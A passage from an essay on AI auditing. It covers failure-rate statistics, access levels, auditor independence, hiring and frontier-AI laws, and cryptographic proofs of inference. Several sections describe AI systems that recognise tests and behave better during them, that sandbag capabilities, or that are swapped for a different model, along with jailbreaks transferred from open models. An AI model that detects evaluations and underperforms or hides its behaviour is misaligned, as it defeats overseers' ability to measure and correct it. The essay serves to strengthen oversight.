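Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With n = 385, the limit is 0.8 per cent. Even if the 385 men were a random sample of Microsoft's users, the score of 0.0 per cent would be compatible with an error on one face in 130.

The same rule applies to the imaginary developer whose model refuses requests for help with making chemical weapons. After 5,000 refusals in 5,000 tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,700. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 tests with no failures, or about 474,000 if the model fails one.

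Auditors also have to judge the answers. At a minute each, 300,000 answers would take one person 5,000 hours, so auditors will probably use software. If the software misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. A system exactly at the limit still has a one in twenty chance of passing an audit, so a developer who can commission twenty audits and publish only one has a good chance of getting a pass.

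These problems are manageable with enough money and care. It is harder to ensure that the tests resemble real use, which includes making them independent of each other. If an auditor makes 300,000 prompts by rewording the same 100 requests, and the rewording makes no difference to the model, the auditor has in effect run only 100 tests. The limit is then 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000.

The mix of inputs matters just as much. IJB-A, one of the two older face collections, was 59.4 per cent lighter-skinned men and 4.4 per cent darker-skinned women. IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5 per cent on that collection, instead of 12, if its error rate for each group had stayed the same. A customer whose users differ from both collections can't rely on either figure, even though neither is wrong.

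For the refusal claim, the users who matter are those who choose their inputs to make the system fail. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the model's training. A random test with 300,000 prompts would miss it about three times in four, and the claim of less than 1 in 100,000 would be true as an average. But the first person to find the phrasing can use it every time and post it online. The average failure rate over ordinary requests is therefore the wrong quantity for this claim, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

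### When a system recognises the test

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the conditions of an emissions test and cut emissions only during it. Inspectors' measurements were accurate for the test but did not show what the cars emitted on the road.

An AI audit can go wrong in the same way. A company might recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a different model. Checking which model answered is a separate problem with its own methods. The company might also learn the test questions in advance and train the model on them without fixing the underlying fault. Or the model itself might detect that it is being tested and respond differently. Researchers call it sandbagging when a system performs below its real ability in a test, for example by giving poor answers to questions about weapons that it could answer well.

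If the system recognises a fraction q of the tests and always behaves well on those, only the remaining tests provide any information, and the 3/n limit on the failure rate in ordinary use becomes 3/(n(1 − q)). If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, 300,000 clean results support a limit of only 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the results support no claim about ordinary use. The auditor usually cannot measure q from outside.

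*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing by queries alone, arguing in part that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is true only if the system behaves the same way for auditors as for other users. Once a service is open to the public, auditors can make that more likely by using fake accounts and paid volunteers. These methods help much less before release, when the only outsiders using the model are its testers.

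### What more access adds

An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this leaves too much unexamined. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading systems had mainly been black-box. They distinguish these levels:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
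|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks borrowed from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any analysis on the model, but no way to copy its weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
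| White-box | The weights and all internal computations | Attacks that use gradients, study of the model's inner workings, further training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the system |

Their central point is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. To argue that a failure doesn't exist, it helps to know something about how the system computes its answers.

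White-box access also makes searching for failures much more efficient. For an image classifier, the auditor can calculate the gradient, which is a measure of how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Instead of guessing, the auditor changes all the pixels in the direction that most worsens the output, then repeats the calculation. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, but the auditor can still use gradients to find promising words to swap. The resulting text often looks like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of trying it.

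Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attackers who had no access to either model's weights. They developed the attacks on an open model, then used them on GPT-4 and Claude 2. This somewhat weakens the case for giving auditors access to weights, because outsiders can sometimes find effective attacks without it. But an auditor who relies on attacks developed on an open model can't tell whether a failed attack means that the system is robust or only that it differs from the open model.

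Auditors who can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further, can also look for abilities that it doesn't show in ordinary tests. Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model may still have the knowledge to answer them, and fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can bring it out. Fine-tuning could be very useful for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, because questioning alone wouldn't reveal the abilities it withholds.

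Studying a model's inner workings might provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. A white-box auditor can also train a separate classifier to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't predict this, the model probably isn't using the information. This is better evidence than a set of harmless conversations, but it isn't proof, because the information could be there in a form the classifier can't read. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

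With outside-the-box access, auditors can answer questions that no test of the finished system can settle. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked. Buolamwini and Gebru could have used such access to find out whether darker-skinned women were rare in the companies' training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "helpful-only" models to the list, versions that the developer has not trained to refuse requests. With one of these, an auditor can measure a model's capabilities separately from its tendency to refuse.

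How much access an audit needs depends on the claim. *Gender Shades* needed only the ordinary commercial service, and its results were clear enough that three companies changed their products. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a good case that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it provides evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internals and exposes fewer secrets. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. For a claim that something dangerous almost never happens, Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access is stronger, because ordinary inputs may never trigger such rare failures.

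### Secrets, leaks and proposed remedies

Developers worry that deeper access would expose trade secrets, or let someone steal a model and misuse it. They also have less respectable reasons to refuse, since an audit might reveal poor performance or careless management, which could damage the company's reputation and perhaps make it legally liable. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better than source code access for checking a system's performance. Sandvig and colleagues had also doubted the value of reading code, but besides reading it, white-box auditors can run the system, alter it and measure what happens inside.

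Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of a leak. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors send programs to run there, which is the de facto white-box access in the table. Auditors could first develop their programs on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), on general-purpose AI, also mentions isolated computing environments and encrypted connections.

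Keeping the weights on the server isn't enough to protect them. An auditor who can see certain combinations of weights and internal values may be able to reconstruct the weights, while a small subset of the weights might be harmless to share. Somebody therefore has to decide which requests are safe. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which the developer can object and have the dispute settled. Designing a connection that is flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers was still an open problem in 2024.

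Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts could bind them to secrecy, and rules like those for financial auditors could forbid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that the remaining risk of a leak could be comparable to the risk from the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This is plausible for an auditor in the same country, but less convincing for an inspector from a rival state, whose government might want the weights enough to outweigh the inspector's fear of a lawsuit.

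Access had changed little by the start of 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January that outsiders often had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and that pre-launch access rarely began more than a few weeks ahead. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposed three levels of access and described the middle one as clearly within reach for the leading companies. The highest would include white-box access and probably give evaluators more than 20 business days to use it.

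The proposal drew on research from 2024 and 2025 in which white-box access was the most useful kind of access for finding harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities and possible sandbagging. All of that evidence came from models whose weights anyone could download. No outside evaluators had yet piloted white-box methods on a closed model, so it was unknown how well they would detect sandbagging in the leading companies' closed models.

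## Who performs third-party audits, and with what powers

*Gender Shades* tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that anyone could use. The companies did not choose the researchers, who did not need any company's permission to publish. An outsider who wants to examine a language model before its release is in a weaker position, because the developer decides whether to grant access, negotiates the contract and may also pay for the audit.

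An auditor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who gives it access and who can stop it from publishing. A company that selects its own auditor can avoid strict ones. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want another contract. Even a charity that takes no money from the company needs access to its next model, so it has a reason to soften its criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their terms in private, that developers heavily influence what gets published, and that they sometimes don't name the evaluators they used.

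Companies also audit themselves. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for internal audits, in which a company's own auditors collect documents throughout development and test the system before launch. These auditors can see almost everything, but their employer can ignore or conceal what they find. In a contracted evaluation, an outside organisation evaluates the system on terms the company has accepted. Under outside oversight, the law gives the auditor a right of access that the company cannot withdraw. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make developers accountable, and that much depends on the design of the institutions around them.

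### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, makes audits compulsory for software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome.

The audit is a short calculation. For each sex and racial group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the software selected by the share for the group with the highest rate, which gives the group's impact ratio. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could report a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software,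 although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied the law's first months by having 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent), although surveys suggest that many employers use such software.

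The study couldn't establish that any of the other employers was breaking the law. Local Law 144 applies only to software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human judgment. Under the city's narrow definition, software qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law might therefore apply to only one of two employers that buy the same product. An applicant has no way to find out how much weight an employer gives the score.

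A missing report could mean that the employer used no such software, had decided that its software was exempt, or had commissioned an audit and kept the result to itself. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". It prevents outsiders from counting the employers that don't comply. Metcalf, a co-author of the study, said that employers had "almost unlimited discretion", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An earlier version of the rule would have covered most automated hiring tools. In the same article, Ben Fichter, whose firm audits such tools, said many employers were arguing that theirs did not entirely replace human decisions and so fell outside the law. The rules set a different test, but employers apply it to their own tools.

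The published results were mostly good. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of which were above 0.8. This may be because employers with poor results had a strong incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them. The largest fine for a violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

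Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits, because the city appeared to keep no public collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Many were missing data, such as the sex or race of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found that these gaps could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. Suppose that in the example above another 60 people applied without stating their sex, and the software selected 10 of them. If all 60 were women, the software selected 55 of 160 women, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.69. Most employers lease the software, and typically neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's code or training data.

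The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. His announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

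Laws on the most capable AI systems can avoid part of this problem, because few companies build them. New York State's RAISE Act, for example, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A company's revenue is much harder to dispute than how much weight its managers give a score.

### Testing by invitation

Outside testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, began as a voluntary arrangement. The testers include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deception. Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. They found safety problems that developers fixed before launch, so voluntary testing has had some effect.

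Third-party auditing of frontier AI was still a very small field at the end of 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, while the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Evaluators sometimes had only days for an assessment, and some developers updated a model during testing, which invalidated the earlier results. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports no known case of outside testing of a Chinese system before its release.

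A few reviews went beyond testing a model. METR reviewed the methods and evidence in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In another case, METR read an unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. This may be the most useful thing an auditor can do for outsiders, who otherwise have to guess what a company has redacted.

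### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes replacing these occasional tests with regular audits of whole companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the work. The paper's corresponding author, Miles Brundage, was also first author on the 2020 paper that recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund audits.

The proposal covers whole companies because a correct finding about one product can be misleading about the rest. The chatbot that customers use may have good safeguards while staff use a more capable model without them. Or the company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights on a poorly defended server. Anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards.

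Each audit would state one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some private documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's own statements, abilities that are hard to bring out, anything about other systems | $300,000–600,000 |
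| 2, moderate | Months; some internal data from models, samples of training logs, records of computing power, staff interviews | The auditor repeated the company's tests, and the company followed its own rules for this release | Problems outside the samples, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; weights, all relevant records, continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with chips or monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
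| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown ways of cheating, undiscovered flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The imaginary developer described earlier claimed to have trained its model with under 10^25 FLOP. At level 1, the auditor would largely take the developer's word for the figure. At level 2, the auditor would compare it with samples of the logs and the developer's records of chip use, which would probably catch careless bookkeeping but not a second training run that the developer had left out of the records. At level 3, the auditor would account for all of the developer's computing power and could report that no large second run took place, provided the monitoring equipment worked. At level 4, the auditor would also check whether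 anyone had tampered with the equipment.

The biggest difference is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, auditors can find mistakes and negligence but have to assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. Financial auditors also distinguish error from fraud, but the public often believes that a clean audit rules out both. A company with a level 1 audit might easily benefit from the same misunderstanding. AVERI's answer is to print the level in every report.

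The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 only level 1 was in use. The paper expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The dates for the top two levels look optimistic, because a level 3 auditor needs white-box access to every model and a reliable account of all computing power, and the paper reports that developers had rarely, if ever, let outside evaluators see a model's internals. The levels rest on analogies with finance and arms control, but trials in which a company hides a fault and auditors try to find it would be a better basis.

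### Laws and pledges in 2026

Several governments and companies adopted some form of outside audit in 2026, but they gave auditors very different powers.

| Measure | When an audit takes place | Who may do it | Penalty or incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | An independent auditor | The audit is a legal duty |
| California SB 813 | When a company chooses | Organisations with state credentials | An audit can reduce legal liability |
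| California AB 1405 | When a company chooses | From 2029, only registered auditors who meet independence rules | Unregistered auditors may not sell these audits |
| EU AI Act | When the European Commission decides to evaluate a general-purpose model | The Commission or experts it appoints | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Continuously, inside the company | Outside evaluators whom the company admits | No legal penalty |
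| White House Accord | After the company hires an auditor, due by the end of 2026 | An external auditor whom the company hires | No legal penalty |

Illinois went furthest among the American states by requiring an audit. Its other requirements are similar to those of California and New York, which make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes the Illinois audit as an annual compliance audit. Such an audit checks whether a company has done what it was supposed to do, not whether its systems are safe, so a company with undemanding safety rules could pass by following them.

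California regulated the auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not have an interest likely to impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. But neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires a developer to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September, and nine days later ordered officials to bring some SB 813 deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier companies.

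The European Union has the clearest legal right of access, at least on paper. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies, if the developer's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate very large-scale risks. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that commits them to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it when *Frontier AI Auditing* was published.

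In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators' access depends on these promises, so the host company can still ask them to leave.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for what they must test and puts no federal agency in charge. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four steps involves publishing them, so customers and foreign governments may learn nothing from the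 audits.

According to CNA, the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on time might therefore have no agreed standard to apply for the first month.

Other plans were still unfinished in late 2026. New York State opened a registration portal for frontier developers in November and launched a university centre to evaluate advanced systems and help review developers' safety frameworks. Members of Congress from both parties had proposed bills requiring independent audits, but Tam reported that none had become law.

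### The risk of capture

The campaign group Transparency Coalition writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". Those firms have a mixed record, and failed to prevent the accounting scandals that brought down the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard. An auditor that depends on a few large clients may become lenient, without anyone intending it, because losing one would be expensive. Safety regulators made a similar mistake when they let Boeing certify much of its own work before the two crashes of its 737 MAX.

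This problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, rules on independence often treat a client as too important if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. If an auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and each paid the same amount, each would provide about 17 per cent. Even an auditor that had won the whole market would therefore break the rule, unless it also did other work.

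There are also few qualified people, and many of them own shares in the companies or used to work for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* would forbid lead auditors to own shares directly in the company they audit, but would let former employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This is a reasonable compromise while the field is small, though it means a lead auditor may depend on people with a conflict of interest for the hardest parts of the work.

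Defenders of private auditing reply that other industries reformed it instead of abandoning it. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can bar them from auditing public companies. AVERI wants a similar body for AI. Evaluators have also started to write their own rules. METR, AVERI and others formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. An oversight board is the better safeguard, because a voluntary standard can't stop a developer from hiring an evaluator who ignores it.

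*Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying mainly on governments to perform audits, because most struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and because a government that both makes the rules and performs the audits would hold a great deal of power. The first reason is less convincing than the second, since by the paper's own figures the British institute had more technical staff than METR and Apollo had staff of any kind.

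Changing who pays for audits may matter more than changing who employs the auditors. The money could come from an industry levy, a regulator, or insurers, who would want accurate audits because they pay when something goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't choose between these options and says there is little evidence on how well they work.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed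 several things at once, it doesn't show which of them mattered most. A central fund would be simple to set up for a handful of AI developers. Random assignment would be harder because it needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job, and a second measurement of a model is of little use unless both auditors have the same access.

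## Cryptographic proofs that a stated model was run

When an auditor inspects a developer's secrets, everyone else still has to trust the audit. Cryptography can instead let the developer keep its secrets and publish evidence that anyone can check. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for automated decisions by governments and companies. For example, a tax authority can't publish its rule for choosing whom to investigate, because tax cheats would learn how to avoid investigation. Publishing the rule also wouldn't show that the authority had applied it in any particular case.

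Under the proposal, the authority publishes hash commitments to its rule, to the facts of each case and to the outcome. A court can later order it to reveal what it committed to. Since the authority could commit to nonsense and nobody would find out until it had to reveal the contents, it adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed outcome. The proof reveals nothing else about the rule, the facts or the outcome. If every taxpayer's proof refers to the same commitment for the rule, the authority must have applied one rule to all of them.

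Some rules involve chance, such as those of the US diversity visa lottery, and an official could rerun a lottery until a friend won. Kroll and colleagues proposed that the software derive all its random choices from a single starting number, called a seed. The seed would combine a number the agency committed to long in advance with one the applicant supplies, so that neither the agency nor the applicant could steer the result.

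Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. A bank could commit to a rule that penalises applicants from poor districts, then prove that it had applied the rule to everyone. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. Kroll and colleagues also warned in a footnote that their methods can be inefficient, and inefficiency has been the main obstacle for neural networks.

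### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the standard method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test checks the answer with about 3n² multiplications.

The product of A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]] is [[19,22],[43,50]]. Suppose the prover reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. If C is correct, multiplying C by r must give the same answer.

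- With r = (1,1), B times r is (11,15), and A times that is (41,93). The reported C gives (41,94), which exposes the error.
- With r = (1,0), both sides give (19,43). The zero removes the column that contains the error, so the test misses it.

At least half of all possible lists expose any given error. Switching a list's entry for a wrong column from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, changes the two sides of the comparison by different amounts, so the two sides can't agree both before and after the switch. Each repetition with a new random list therefore at least halves the chance of missing the error, and twenty repetitions bring it below one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, twenty repetitions take about 6 × 10^9 multiplications, while computing the product takes 10^12.

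The prover must report C before it learns r, because otherwise it could place an error where the test would miss it. The verifier also needs both A and B. A later system, Slalom, used the test to let a secure processor check multiplications done by a faster, untrusted chip.

Checking every layer of a network with Freivalds' test would require the prover to send each layer's result. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) avoided this with an older technique called the sum-check protocol. They imagined a client who rents a cloud server to run a network and wants to know that the provider hasn't substituted a simpler one.

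The sum-check protocol lets the client check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the server claims that g(x,y) = xy + 2x adds up to 5 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 0, 2 and 3.)

1. The server adds up the cases for y only and sends the formula h(x) = 5x. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 5.
2. The client picks a random x, say 4. Since h(4) = 20, the server now has to show that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 20.
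3. The server sends g(4,y) = 4y + 8. The client checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 12, add up to 20.
4. The client picks a random y, say 7. The server's formula gives 36, and the client works out for itself that g(4,7) = 28 + 8 = 36.

Now suppose the server claims a total of 6. It has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 6x, which gives 24 instead of 20 at x = 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so unless the client happens to pick the crossing point, the server has to defend another false claim in the next round. At the end the client evaluates g itself and finds the mismatch. This saves no work with four terms, but a sum over twenty such variables has about a million terms and takes only twenty rounds.

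Each number in a matrix product is a sum of this kind. Ghodsi and colleagues start from a claim about the network's output and use the protocol to turn it into a claim about the previous layer. They repeat this until only a claim about the original input remains, which the client can check directly because it has the input. The random numbers come from a range of more than 10^18, which keeps the chance of missing a wrong result below one in a billion.

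The largest network tested recognised speech and, judging by its layer sizes, had about 12 million weights. Producing the proof added 5 per cent to the server's running time. Checking it was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, depending on how many inputs the client checked together.

These figures depended on two restrictions. The client had to know the weights, so the protocol cannot be used to check a developer who wants to keep them secret. The network's activation functions could only square their inputs, because the protocol works with polynomials and ReLU is not a polynomial. Squaring made little difference to accuracy on the small tasks in the experiments, but developers of larger networks rarely use it.

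### Proving an inference without revealing the weights

Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, removed both restrictions for the image classifier MobileNet v2. Later systems use different mathematics but follow broadly the same steps.

The developer first publishes the network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) and a commitment to its weights. It also rounds the weights to whole numbers, because proving the floating-point arithmetic of an ordinary chip would take far more computation.

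Next, software turns the network into arithmetic constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step of the computation is right. For a node with weights 2 and −3 and inputs 4 and 1, the constraints require one number to equal 2 × 4, another to equal −3 × 1, and a third to equal their sum, which is 5. The ReLU is awkward to write as an equation, so Kang and colleagues list its possible inputs and outputs in a public table. The table contains (5, 5) but not (5, 6), so a prover who reports an output of 6 would fail the check.

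The developer then runs the network and fills in all the numbers, of which a real network may have many millions. It encodes them as polynomials and commits to the polynomials. If any constraint fails, the two sides of an equation between polynomials differ. Different polynomials agree at very few points, so checking the equation at one random point will almost certainly expose the error. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the values it reveals at that point disclose nothing about the weights.

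The prover computes the random point by hashing everything it has committed to so far, whereas in an interactive protocol the verifier would supply it. Changing any of the numbers would change the hash, and therefore the point, so it is impractical to choose false numbers that pass the check at a known point. The result is a single file that anyone, including a court, can check later. The verifier needs the input, the output, the architecture, the commitment and the proof.

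Kang and colleagues needed 41 minutes to produce a proof for one image with the most accurate version of MobileNet they tested. The proof was 6 kilobytes and took 10 seconds to verify. Phones can run MobileNet in a fraction of a second, so checking the proof took longer than running the network. A customer who had the weights would do better to rerun the network, but in this setting the customer doesn't have them.

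A customer can save money on proofs by checking only a random sample of predictions. Kang and colleagues calculate that, for their smallest network, checking 366 predictions costs about $61 and shows with 95 per cent confidence that the provider has tampered with fewer than 1 per cent. Google charged $1,500 for a million predictions from its image service, so checking would add 4 per cent to that bill if Google's network cost the same to prove. The provider commits to its weights in advance and doesn't know which predictions the customer will check. Sampling is good at catching a provider who routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it would probably miss one who cheated on a single important request.

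### What the proofs cost

*zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, later produced proofs for a language model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT*, by Wenjie Qu and colleagues, followed in 2025. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) reports the main figures for both systems but no verification times. The newest results are in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proves how well a model scores on texts that an auditor chooses.

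| System | Weights in the network | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghodsi and colleagues (2017) | About 12 million, known to the verifier | 5% on top of running the network | Under 8 KB for 2,048 inputs | 8 to 82 times faster than running the network |
| Kang and colleagues (2022), smallest network | Under 3.5 million | 163 seconds | 7 KB | 0.7 seconds |
| Kang and colleagues (2022), most accurate network | Under 3.5 million | 2,458 seconds | 6 KB | 10 seconds |
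| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes | About 200 KB | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 25 seconds | – | – |
| Liang and colleagues (2026), four smaller models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | About 20 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues (2026), largest model | 13 billion | 131 seconds | – | Under 0.5 seconds |

The researchers used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the table is only a rough guide to progress. The times for Kang and colleagues also exclude tying the proof to a commitment, which they estimate takes about as long as proving the inference. Liang and colleagues timed the separate operations on made-up numbers, estimated some times from measurements at other sizes, and added the times together. They did not time a complete proof for a real model, and a complete system may well be slower.

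By a rough calculation, the proof takes about 1,500 times as long as running the model. A language model does about two operations per weight for every token, so 13 billion weights and 512 tokens need about 1.3 × 10^13 operations. Liang and colleagues used an Nvidia A100, a chip that can do about 3 × 10^14 operations a second in a number format common for language models. Even at half that speed, it would run the model in under a tenth of a second, while the proof takes 131 seconds. For OPT-1.3B, one of the smaller models, the same calculation gives about 7,000 times.

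The developer also has to commit to the weights, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion. This matters less than the proving time because the developer commits to the weights only once and can reuse the commitment in every later audit.

Long texts are a bigger problem because language models use a step called attention, which compares each token with the others. A text 16 times as long therefore needs 256 times as many comparisons. In the smaller models, one part of attention already took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time at 512 tokens. If that part's proving time grew in proportion to the number of comparisons, it alone would take about two and a half hours for OPT-1.3B at 8,192 tokens. Conversations with current systems are often longer than 8,192 tokens.

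Some researchers have tried to make proofs work for the largest models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system and claims that it can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The proofs do not get larger or take longer to check as the model grows. This helps the verifier, but the main burden is the time the developer needs to produce the proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which should at least make it easier to divide the work among many machines.

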